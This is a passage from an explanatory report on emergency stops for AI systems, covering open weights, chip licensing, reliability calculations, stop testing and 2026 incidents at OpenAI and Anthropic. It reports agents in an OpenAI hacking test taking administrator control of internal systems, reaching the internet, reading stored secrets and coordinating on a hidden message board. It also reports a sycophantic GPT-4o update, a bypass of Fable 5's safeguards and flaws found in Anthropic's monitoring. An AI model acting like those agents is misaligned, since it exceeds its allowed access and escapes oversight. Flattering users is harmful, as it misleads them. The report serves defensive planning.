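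Safety software has flaws like any other software. Axios reports that METR, a research nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by the time of the report. Attacking a system with its owner's permission is the safest way to find such weaknesses, but publishing the details before the flaws are fixed would help the next attacker.

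### Open weights and chips

Every stop described so far depends on controlling something the AI needs. A developer loses that control when it openly releases a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without contacting the developer. The developer can remove the download page and close its own service, but neither affects existing copies. If 10,000 people have the file and 99% delete it, 100 copies remain, and anyone who has one can make more. They can also remove any stop that the developer built into the accompanying software.

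How easily an AI system can be stopped depends heavily on where its copies run. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a system that runs only in data centres, but they doubt that anyone could stop one that had spread across personal computers. Their ideas for further research include switching off parts of the electricity grid, which would also cut power to unrelated homes and businesses.

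Chip-level stops would give governments another point of control. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only with a valid "operating license". HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar proposal, in which a small additional processor would hold a certificate that a regulator renews periodically. In both designs, the chip would stop working when its authorization lapsed. A regulator that could refuse renewal could therefore stop an open model on those chips even if their owner would not cooperate.

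In an emergency, a chip with a 30-day licence could keep running for up to a month after the regulator decided to stop it, unless the regulator could also send an immediate order. A one-hour licence would stop the chip within an hour, but a fault at the regulator lasting longer than that could shut down every chip with such a licence, including those in hospitals. Hackers would have a strong reason to attack the licensing system, and a government could use it to shut down projects it disliked.

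A licence also applies to the chip rather than to a particular model, so refusing to renew it would stop both a harmful agent and a hospital's translation tool if they shared the hardware. Chips already sold without the mechanism would keep working, as would most personal computers. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of hardware controls as low, the grade they give ideas that lack working prototypes. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist but that the think tank considers them too easy to circumvent. On either assessment, regulators cannot yet rely on these controls for an emergency stop.

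Organisations can still protect their own systems from models they cannot switch off. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, quoted by IT Brew, advises them to control their own agents and block outside ones with familiar defences such as attack detection. For example, a school that cannot shut down a stranger's copy of an open model can set its mail server not to send messages for that copy.

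## How is a stop tested before deployment?

A fault in the stop for the school's email agent can stay hidden for years, whereas somebody notices within a day if the agent itself breaks down, because emails fail to arrive. Suppose the stop works by telling the mail server to refuse the agent's emails, and the password it needs to do this expires in March. The button still lights up and the agent keeps sending emails as usual, so nobody discovers the fault until June, when the clerk presses the button and the emails keep going out.

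Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching slides on safety systems, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, distinguish failures that are evident immediately from those that stay hidden until the next test or emergency. In a proof test, staff operate the whole stop to look for hidden faults before an emergency exposes them.

### How often a rarely used stop fails

Engineers measure a stop's reliability by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it won't work at the moment someone needs it. For a single channel, meaning one complete route from the button to the effect, the formula is:

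PFD ≈ (hidden failure rate × test interval) / 2

The formula divides by 2 because a failure can occur at any point between two tests, so on average it has lasted half the interval when a test reveals it. If the school's stop develops one hidden failure every ten years and the office tests it once a year, the PFD is 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05, meaning the stop would fail in one emergency out of 20. With weekly tests, the PFD falls to about 0.001, or one emergency in 1,000.

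With weekly tests, the office would press the button about 520 times for every fault it found, and staff may lose patience and conclude that the tests are pointless.

The formula also assumes that each test reveals every hidden failure. Suppose the weekly test checks the button and the mail server but never the payment service. It reveals 85% of failures, and the other 15% remain until the company rebuilds the system after five years. The PFD is then:

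(0.85 × 0.1 × 1/52 + 0.15 × 0.1 × 5) / 2 ≈ 0.038

That is about 40 times worse than 0.001, and nearly all of it comes from the payment service, which nobody tests. Adding that service to the test would help far more than testing every day.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop guide from an industry group, works through a system that closes valves when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. The valves account for about four-fifths of the system's chance of failure, and its computers for less than 0.2%. Testing a valve without checking for internal leaks finds only 85% of its faults. Allowing for incomplete tests throughout the system raises the expected failure rate from one in 717 demands to one in 295. In an AI product, the service that has to refuse the agent's actions corresponds to the valve, so a test that ends at the agent's dashboard omits the service most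 worth checking.

When a test finds a fault, the agent should not keep running while someone repairs the stop. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a two-channel system takes a month to repair and gives no protection during that time. The repairs add more than 50 times as much to the chance of failure as hidden faults do, but they add nothing if the equipment it protects stays off until the repair is done.

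### Why a second channel helps less than expected

Suppose the office adds a second stop that cuts the agent's network connection, and either stop is enough by itself. If their failures were independent, both would have to fail in the same test interval, and the PFD would be about (hidden failure rate × test interval)² / 3. With yearly tests, that is 0.0033, compared with 0.05 with one stop.

Some causes disable both stops at once. They may depend on the same administrator's account, or the same technician may have set both up wrongly. Engineers often assume that a fixed share of failures has a common cause. With a share of 10%, the formula becomes:

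PFD ≈ (0.9 × rate × interval)² / 3 + (0.1 × rate × interval) / 2

The first term covers separate failures and the second covers shared ones. The last column of the table gives the matching safety integrity level (SIL) in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems:

| Stop | Separate failures | Shared failures | Total PFD | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 0.05 | Not applicable | 0.05 | SIL 1 |
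| One channel, weekly test | 0.00096 | Not applicable | 0.00096 | SIL 3 |
| Two channels, yearly test | 0.0027 | 0.005 | 0.0077 | SIL 2 |
| Two channels, weekly test | 0.000001 | 0.000096 | 0.000097 | SIL 4 |

Shared causes account for 65% of the two-channel total with yearly tests and 99% with weekly tests. With weekly tests, a third channel would barely reduce the total, but halving the shared causes would almost halve it. Giving the two stops different accounts, networks and installers is therefore a better use of money than buying another stop.

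Each safety integrity level (SIL) requires a probability of failure on demand (PFD) ten times lower than the level below, from between 0.1 and 0.01 for SIL 1 to between 0.0001 and 0.00001 for SIL 4. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives traffic lights as an example of a system that could require SIL 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls as one that would need SIL 4. Higher levels typically also require stricter design and more rigorous testing, so a school cannot turn an ordinary button into a SIL 3 device just by testing it every week.

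### What a run of clean trials proves

The PFD formula needs a failure rate, which nobody knows for a new stop. Testers can instead operate the stop many times and count the failures. If it fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

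After 300 trials without a failure, the testers can claim a failure rate of at most about 1%, and after 3,000, at most 0.1%. If each trial takes ten minutes including the reset, 3,000 trials take three weeks of continuous work on one copy of the system. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the testers then repair the fault, they must restart the count, because the earlier trials tested the stop before it was repaired.

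Trials without a failure show only that the stop worked at the time. A stop that succeeds three thousand times in January can fail in March if a password it needs expires, so the office needs regular proof tests after deployment.

*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a technical chapter on applying these calculations to software, explains that the rule requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure. Each trial must also start from a proper initial state, and testers must not overlook a software error because a hardware fault happened at the same time.

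Pressing the school's stop 300 times on one quiet afternoon is almost the same as repeating a single trial 300 times. In Khan's tests of agent frameworks, actions got through a pause only if the model had planned them in parallel, so any number of trials without parallel planning would have missed the failure. Testers should therefore vary the task, the time of day and the length of the queue, and count the trials in each condition separately.

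### Software faults and changing models

Unlike wear in a machine part, an error in software is present from the first day. According to the same chapter, software is a design for a computation, and it fails whenever circumstances expose a mistake in that design. On this view, such failures contribute nothing to the PFD that the hardware formula measures. A proof test can reveal that a program has frozen, and a restart gets it running again but doesn't remove a mistake in the design.

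If a stop fails whenever more than 500 emails are waiting, weekly tests with a short queue will pass for years. Installing the same program on a second server won't help, because both copies contain the same mistake, so it will always make them fail together.

Stops are harder to test for AI because the system under test keeps changing. If the vendor updates the agent's model every month and the office tests the stop every week, each version gets about four trials. Four trials without a failure support only the claim that the stop fails less than 53% of the time. A stop outside the agent changes less often, so its trials remain valid for longer. But an updated model may plan its work differently or use a new tool, so testers should repeat the trials that depend on the model's behaviour.

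Automatic triggers are harder still to verify. The National Academies explain that engineers test a novelty detector, which flags inputs unlike a model's training data, on examples of novelty they already have. The results are valid only if those examples resemble the novel inputs the system will receive after deployment, which nobody can check beforehand. Testers can therefore gather good evidence that a stop works when someone orders it, but much weaker evidence that a monitor will trigger it in an unforeseen situation.

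ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, gives guidance on three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. An out-of-band stop for an AI-controlled machine falls under the second case.

The two organisations are also preparing a specification, TS 22440, with requirements for similar uses. *Artificial intelligence*, a notice for the first part from the German standards body DIN, says that engineers should use that part together with the existing functional safety standards. It would therefore supplement the methods of IEC 61508. The comment period on ISO/IEC's draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

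### A plan in six steps

Before the school lets its email agent write to parents, the testers could work through these steps:

| Step | What the testers do | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard analysis | List the harms the agent could do and the ways a stop could fail to prevent them | Every entry has a test, or a named manager has accepted the risk in writing |
| 2. Acceptance limits | Set the longest tolerable delay and list what must have ceased by then | The limits are in writing before the first trial, and nobody relaxes them to get a pass |
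| 3. Full load | Stop the agent at its busiest | 300 trials in a row meet the limits |
| 4. Fault injection | Break one part at a time, then order a stop | The agent stops within the limits, and staff learn which part is broken |
| 5. Unannounced drills | Stage an incident for whoever is on duty | That person orders the stop in time without asking anyone |
| 6. Fallback and restart | Run the office without the agent for a day, then restore it | Urgent letters arrive, and the agent sends nothing until a person restarts it |

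The order matters because each step depends on the one before it. Without the hazard analysis, testers would not know which faults to inject, and without limits they could call almost any result a success.

### From hazards to limits

A good hazard analysis finds dangers that no single broken part would cause. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026), head of robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, used a method called STPA to analyse robots that carry goods among warehouse workers at up to 2 metres a second. In STPA, the analyst first lists the losses to avoid, such as a robot injuring a worker, and then works out how each command in the system could contribute to them if it is absent, comes too early or late, or lasts too long.

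In one of Negri's scenarios, radio interference at 2.4 GHz blocks an emergency stop command. The robot sends no acknowledgements, so the sender cannot detect the loss, and neither can the robot. The watchdog, a timer that should trip when a system stops communicating, does not. In another scenario, a system designed for 20 robots handles 50, and its delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. Although every component is working, a robot at full speed would travel an extra 32 centimetres before it began to brake. Both scenarios come from the analysis, not from accident reports.

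Negri derives time limits from the scenarios. The robot's controller must issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person inside its braking distance in 95% of cases, and within 150 milliseconds in all cases. The receiver must acknowledge a safety command within 10 milliseconds. If it does not, the sender repeats the command up to three times, and every command must arrive within 50 milliseconds. These figures are targets for a design still in development. The planned tests are more than 10,000 simulated scenarios, a 30-day run with ten robots and then a six-month run with 120.

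Repeating a command works well against brief, random losses. If each message has an independent 10% chance of getting lost, a command sent four times fails to arrive only once in 10,000 tries. But interference that lasts a tenth of a second would be a shared cause of failure, blocking all four messages. A heartbeat would be safer in that case because the robot stops whenever it loses contact. No test can confirm that every command will arrive, and 3,000 deliveries without a loss would show only that the loss rate is probably below 0.1%.

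The school can base its time limits on how much harm it can repair. If staff can phone 100 parents in a day to correct a mistake, and the agent sends 20 emails a minute, the whole stop must take no more than five minutes. The school might allow three minutes to notice the problem, one to decide and one for everything after the order. The office in the earlier example took 16 minutes, so it would have failed.

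The limit should apply to the slowest stops as well as the average. If 95 stops out of 100 take ten seconds and the other five take ten minutes, the average is about 40 seconds, which looks acceptable even though one stop in 20 would let through 200 wrong emails.

The test needs a separate pass criterion for whether the stop is complete. The mail server, the scheduler and the payment service must each reject a test action that the agent sends after the stop order. The trial also fails if any of them does not reply.

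### Full load and injected faults

A stop has to pass its test when the system is busiest, as Negri's overloaded robots show. For the school, that might be halfway through a mailing to 600 parents, with 12 sub-agents running and the office network congested. Testers can use a copy of the system whose mail server records messages without delivering them. The copy may have different passwords and network rules from the real system, so the last few trials should use the real accounts and send harmless messages to staff.

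Most of the trials don't need the AI model. The testers can replace it with a small program that keeps trying to send emails regardless of what it receives. This tests the stop more harshly than a cooperative model would, and it makes hundreds of trials easy to run and reproduce. The testers can then run a smaller set of trials with the real model to look for actions that the simple program would never attempt.

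Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. The school could begin with five faults:

| Fault | How the testers cause it | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Lost network | They disconnect the control server but leave the mail server within the agent's reach | The mail server refuses the agent's emails once its 30-second permission expires |
| Dead monitor | They end the monitor's program without warning | Within a minute, the clerk gets an alert and the agent can only write drafts |
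| Expired credentials | They let the stop's own password run out | Staff had a warning a week earlier, and the second stop works within the limit |
| Lost order | They discard the first stop command on its way | The control panel shows "not stopped" and sends the command again |
| Disobedient agent | They run the program that ignores every order | The mail server and payment service refuse everything it sends after the deadline |

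Several faults can occur at once in a real emergency. For example, a power cut might disable both the network and the monitor. Five faults make only ten pairs, so the testers can test every pair.

Wen and Tan (2026), in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System on a high-performance system-on-chip*, used fault injection to test a two-channel emergency stop. Their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, supported by Volvo, concerns driverless vehicles in enclosed sites. Two processors of different designs share one chip, and each reads the emergency button and independently determines whether to stop. Every 5 milliseconds they exchange a status message with a sequence number and a checksum, which is used to detect whether the message changed in transit. If their outputs differ for 30 milliseconds, or one receives no valid message from the other for that long, the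 system enters an error state. Each processor also has a watchdog that restarts it if it hangs for 50 milliseconds.

Wen and Tan tested a prototype by disconnecting each of a channel's two button inputs in turn, using software to make one processor report itself as faulty, and falsifying the checksum of that processor's stored program. The prototype detected every fault and entered the error state. The processors detected each other's faults within one monitoring cycle, and the results were the same whichever processor had the fault.

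The times of 5, 30 and 50 milliseconds are design settings. Wen and Tan did not measure how long the system takes to stop after the button is pressed, and their prototype switches indicator lamps, with no connection to a motor or brakes. Some of the software commands also set the fault signal directly, so those trials show that the prototype reacts to a fault signal, but not that it would detect damaged memory. Testing detection as well would require damaging the memory itself and checking whether the prototype raises the signal.

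The thesis also shows how easily a shared cause of failure can go untested. Wen and Tan scored their design 80 on a standard checklist of protections against common-cause failures, where the minimum is 65. Of those points, 25 are for protection against electromagnetic interference, which they did not test. They awarded the points for measures planned for a finished vehicle. Without them, the design would score 55 and fail. The cross-checks would not detect interference that made both processors fail in the same way, because their outputs would still match. A disturbance in their shared power supply could cause such a failure.

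### Drills, fallback and restart

A stop that works in every technical trial still depends on someone using it. In a drill, the testers might show the clerk a realistic series of wrong fee demands in a copy of the system and time the response. To pass, the clerk must order the stop within four minutes of the first wrong email, which is the time the school allowed for noticing and deciding. The clerk must also phone the payment company if it has not confirmed that it is refusing the agent's requests.

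People who expect a drill watch the screen more closely, so an announced drill mainly measures how fast they can press a button. Unannounced drills should cover evenings, holidays and new temporary staff. One person who knows about the drill must be able to call it off if a real emergency occurs. A hospital should run its drills on a copy of the system, since switching off a working alarm could harm a patient.

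Even frequent drills provide little statistical evidence. After 12 successful monthly drills, the failure rate of the human part of the stop could still be as high as 22%. Drills are more useful for finding specific obstacles, such as a locked office or a clerk who thinks only the head teacher may press the button. If the possible harm is too great to accept that much uncertainty, the school needs an automatic stop as well.

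A drill should also test what people do once they understand an alert. When OpenAI staff responded to a June 2026 alert, they let the evaluation continue. A drill that measures only whether people answer a page would have counted that response as a success.

The fallback needs a test long enough to expose its weaknesses. A clerk can easily write to ten parents by hand, but the agent might be suspended for a week. The office could work from a printed contact list for one full day, and the hardest task would be telling parents about an early closure. The fallback passes if the message reaches every parent within an hour. The test would also show whether the only up-to-date list of phone numbers is inside the suspended system.

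To test the restart, the testers stop the agent halfway through a mailing, clear the fault and wait. The restart passes if the agent sends nothing until someone deliberately starts it, its safeguards are working by then and the test payment does not go through twice. Negri's list of unsafe commands includes one that lets a robot move again while a person is still 0.8 metres away. Negri also requires that the safety measures themselves create a new hazard in fewer than 2% of cases. A school could likewise record each stop that interrupted something important, and reconsider the design if they are common.

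### Who should run the tests?

Developers who test their own stops know where the weak points are, can run thousands of trials after each update and don't have to show confidential code to an outsider. But if they overlooked the agent's access to the payment service when designing the stop, they will probably overlook it again when writing the test. In terms of the PFD formula, the design and the test then share a common cause of failure.

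The National Academies recommend that the team testing a safety system be separate from the teams that specify and build it, and that it decide for itself what test data it needs. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently. Agreement among the teams is a sign that the requirements are sound, and each disagreement points to something one team has missed.

A separate team inside the same company still answers to managers who want to launch the product. Those managers could bias the evidence without falsifying any result, by publishing only the best of several sets of trials. A stop that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, but if the company ran ten such sets, it would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one without a failure. An outside verifier can prevent this by recording the number of trials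 in advance and seeing all the results.

Outside testers have weaknesses too. They may know the system less well, see only one version of it and depend on the developer for access or payment. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found flaws the company had missed, but an exercise that long cannot be repeated for every monthly update.

The developer should therefore run most of the trials and give the verifier the complete records. The verifier should repeat a sample of the trials, and choose some of the faults and the dates of the drills without telling the staff. For the school's email agent, a technician from another school could do this in a day. If a system could injure people, the verifier needs the power to delay its launch, because otherwise the developer could deploy it despite a failed test.

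## How long does it take to stop a large AI service, and what stops with it?

A school could list everything its email agent uses on one sheet of paper. At a large AI company, one model may run hundreds of jobs at once and have millions of users, and other companies may sell access to it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took ten days to finish stopping a research model that no customer used, whereas Anthropic withdrew two models from all their users in one evening.

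### OpenAI's ten-day stop

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the company reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or service. Stopping the test would have delayed some research and done little other harm, so under the threshold rule even a modest suspicion of danger would have justified it.

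The on-call staff had their first chance to stop the test on 27 June, but they let it continue after an alert. On 5 July, responders restoring an internal software store that had crashed under the agents' heavy use found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the store offline that day and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and OpenAI let its hacking tests resume on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

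OpenAI restarted the tests before anyone had shown that the cause was gone. It had blocked the weaknesses it found in the store, but the agents still had a reason to look for others. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and the company later found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The leaders in charge of the response did not yet know about the message board the agents were using for these discussions.

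The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July and concerned activity inside its own systems. Counting from the agents' return to the internet, the delays fall into the links of the chain roughly as follows, with all times in UTC:

| Link | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Agents reach the internet, 8 July, 00:06 | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours |
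| Decide and command | Alert | Responders begin stopping runs, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Propagate to the whole test | First runs stop | OpenAI blocks all new launches, by 20 July | Up to 30 hours |
| Propagate to the whole model | First runs stop | Training and use of the model and its derivatives stop, 25 July | About 6 days |
| Confirm | Staff report the model family's work shut down, by 23 July | Staff find and shut down one more copy, 29 July | About 6 days |
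| Settle, in part | First runs stop | Responders delete an administrator account the agents had made, 20 July, 00:55 | 7 hours 18 minutes |

Detection took 98% of the time before the first runs stopped. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert, so a faster response on 19 July could not have prevented it, but it could have protected OpenAI. At 14:43, more than two and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys, and at 16:48 they created the administrator account. The default-to-pause rule that OpenAI adopted in August allows about an hour for the response, which would have ended the runs before either event.

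In June, by contrast, the alert came quickly, within about a day of the agents taking control of the software store. The weakest step was the decision.

The long delay after 19 July had a different cause. OpenAI first stopped the test's active runs, then the test everywhere, then the family of models, then other models derived from the main one. Some of those six days may count as time spent deciding, because the company widened the stop as it learned more. But the copy found on 29 July was a checkpoint, a version of a model saved partway through training, and few people were using it. Staff had already reported that all the family's work was shut down. Under the standard Zhu and Wang propose, they should have reported the shutdown as "indeterminate" until someone had checked every saved copy.

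OpenAI is now building a tool to halt tests across the company by type of work, type of agent or task. It also plans to decide in advance who may pause work and who may approve restarting it. The tool can stop only what is on its list of running systems, and such a list tends to omit items like a forgotten checkpoint.

### Two models withdrawn in one evening

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

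The withdrawal began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon took its findings to officials on Thursday 11 June, and that the officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without describing it. Fortune (2026) also reports the 90-minute deadline, again from a source on Anthropic's side.

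The deadline passed without a shutdown. A written order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order used export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may go to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic.

The order still allowed Americans to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of them.

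Anthropic posted the suspension on its status page at 8:50 pm, according to the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). That was about three and a half hours after the letter. Axios reports that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. The stop took about nine hours from the 1 pm call, and nearly half of that time was spent on the dispute over whether to do it.

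Other companies also had to cut off access. Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Claude, told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Anthropic still had an easier job than OpenAI would have in July, because it could refuse requests for two named models at the points where customers connect, without having to find every run and saved copy inside its own company.

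Restoring the models took far longer. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 had been available to the public for less than four days before the shutdown, and it was unavailable for more than 18 days before it returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July. The company promised to restore it on the three big cloud platforms as soon as it could.

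Customers could not have predicted when the restrictions would be lifted. Although the order concerned users' nationality, the fix Anthropic describes is a change to its safeguards. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says this blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the government's concern about foreign users.

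### What the withdrawal cost

The evidence of harm to customers consists mostly of complaints. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June. Many of them were using it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Two days after the order, more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift it. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, but did not put a figure on their losses.

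Anthropic described the withdrawn model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which presumably counts everyone who could have chosen it. Far fewer can have depended on it, since it had been available for only three days. Spending by customers of Ramp, which issues company credit cards, gives a rough idea of how much businesses used it later. In July, after its return, Fable 5 accounted for 8% of those customers' spending on Anthropic, according to figures Willison reproduces. Opus 4.8, which was never withdrawn, accounted for 28%. By that measure, an order against Opus 4.8 would have disrupted about three and a half times as much paid work, and much of that work would have had longer to become routine.

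### Replacing a model instead of stopping it

When OpenAI had to remove a faulty model in April 2025, its users kept their service throughout. An update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also encouraged their anger and their impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

1. **Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April:** OpenAI released the update in stages.
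2. **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, staff were sure that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery.
3. **Monday 28 April:** They began putting the previous version back, which took about 24 hours.

Free users had the old version by Tuesday morning and paying users were due to get it later that day, The Decoder (2025) reported. OpenAI says it took a day to roll back the update so that the service would stay stable and no new faults would be introduced, but some people were still using the faulty version during that time. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, or an average of at least 70 million a day. Not all of them had the faulty version, and the new system prompt had already made it milder.

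Here too, OpenAI had a warning before the release, when some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because its other measurements looked good and a small group of trial users liked the update. It has since called that decision wrong and promised to let concerns like the testers' block a release.

A rollback needs an earlier version that is safe and ready to run. It would not have satisfied an order to keep foreign nationals away from a powerful model, and it can't recall an email that the faulty version has already sent. Where a rollback works, it removes most of the reason to hesitate, because if the stop proves needless, people have lost only the newer model's improvements over the earlier one.

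### What dependent organisations need

Anthropic's customers had no warning and had to arrange their own replacement. Emergency stops will often come without warning, because a day's notice would also give anyone misusing the model another day to do it. Customers can reasonably expect the supplier to tell them clearly, when the stop happens, which models are affected, which still work, and whether to wait or switch.

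Such messages can be late or misleading when they pass through several companies. Netlify, a website host, offers customers access to AI models through a gateway. According to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), Netlify posted a notice at 08:25 UTC on 13 June that requests to Fable 5 were failing, more than seven and a half hours after Anthropic's notice. Netlify marked the incident resolved on 15 June, although the model remained unavailable for another 16 days. A school whose AI tutor reaches its model through a gateway should follow the model developer's status page as well as that of the company it pays.

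Customers cannot count on compensation when a provider suspends a service. Anthropic's standard terms, as quoted in a legal article on Mondaq, allow the company to suspend a service that the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for customers' resulting losses. Larger buyers may be able to negotiate better terms.

The usual advice is to have a second supplier. The law firm Steptoe draws that lesson from the Fable 5 episode, warning its readers against letting anything critical depend on one tool or model. How much a fallback helps depends on why the first model stopped:

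| Fallback | The supplier withdraws one model | The supplier's whole service fails | A government restricts its country's suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same supplier | Works | Fails | Works if the order spares it |
| Model from a second supplier in the same country | Works | Works | May fail as well |
| Open model on the organisation's own computers | Works | Works | Works unless the rules also cover that model |
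| Manual procedure | Works slowly | Works slowly | Works slowly |

The first two rows were tested in June 2026. The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports that customers who moved from Fable 5 to an older Claude model met errors across several of Anthropic's models on 23 June. Customers who hoped to switch to OpenAI could still use its older models, but its newest was available only to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked for that restriction too.

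The United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models. If it asked its allies to do the same, one government would control both the main supply and the fallback of a country that depends on American AI, according to University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which presents a white paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. As engineers would say of a two-channel stop, the two suppliers would share a cause of failure.

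A backup model can also keep a faulty agent running, so the software that switches models must check who ordered the stop. It can move the school's email agent to another model when the developer withdraws the first, but it should leave the agent off whenever the school ordered the stop.

The manual procedure is the only fallback in the table that needs no AI, but it may not keep up during a long outage. If the school's agent writes 60 letters a day and the clerk can write 20, the clerk would be 480 letters behind after the 12 full working days that Fable 5 was unavailable. If only 15 letters a day are urgent, the clerk can send all of those and let the rest wait, provided the school has decided beforehand which letters are urgent. The one-day trial of a fallback would not reveal this backlog. Mondaq similarly says that an accountancy firm whose agent signs up new clients could manage without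 it for a few days, but that losing it for weeks could be disastrous.

Smaller organisations are likely to find all this harder. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, expects them to depend on a few leading models because they cannot afford a wide range. His first recommendation, which costs little, is to list the important processes that use AI, with the provider, data and systems behind each.

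### When a broad stop does more harm than the fault

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio argues in the same article that using a kill switch too readily could cause disruption and economic harm. The June withdrawal gives his argument some support. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable 5, and says every one could produce the single working attack in Amazon's report. If so, a criminal cut off from Fable 5 could have used another model, and the withdrawal prevented very little. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the response seemed out of proportion to it.

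The government saw a different risk. An official told Axios that Mythos was more capable than other companies' models, so a small gap in its safeguards might have been the first sign of a larger one. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order that led to the broad stop would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access when it first learned of the gap.

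Narrower stops answer much of the objection. Suppose withdrawing a model costs its customers £100 million, while a filter that blocks only the dangerous requests costs them £2 million and lets a tenth of the danger through. If doing nothing would cause an expected harm of H, in millions of pounds, the filter leaves a total cost of:

2 + 0.1 × H

Filtering costs less than the £100 million cost of withdrawing the model for any H below £980 million, so only an extreme danger would justify withdrawal. Filtering is also better than doing nothing once H is above about £2.2 million. But if the filter lets half the danger through, withdrawal becomes the better choice once H exceeds £196 million.

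The case for a narrow stop therefore depends on how much of the danger it removes, which is hard to know in an emergency. On 5 July, OpenAI repaired only one service and left the rest of its test intact, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Anthropic's improved filter did not exist on 12 June, and the company announced it only at the end of the month. Excluding foreign users would have kept the models running for Americans, but Anthropic would have needed to check its customers' nationality beforehand, which many would have resented.

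When no narrow stop is ready, a broad one can still be short. If customers' losses are proportional to time, withdrawing a model for one day causes an eighteenth of the losses of withdrawing it for 18 days. The government and Anthropic could have used that one day to find out whether other models could do the same thing, then restored access in stages, starting with the security teams that had the most to lose. Anthropic says it wants a transparent legal process for blocking unsafe models, based on technical facts, and members of Congress have since introduced several bills on emergency stops. A deadline for reviewing each order would help customers of a suspended service more than a longer list of grounds for suspending it.

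## What has happened when AI used in schools had to be stopped?

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was holding a bag of crisps while waiting for a lift home from football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A gun-detection camera system flagged him. Three officials checked the image and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes later, made him kneel and handcuffed him.

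### A cancelled alert that still brought the police

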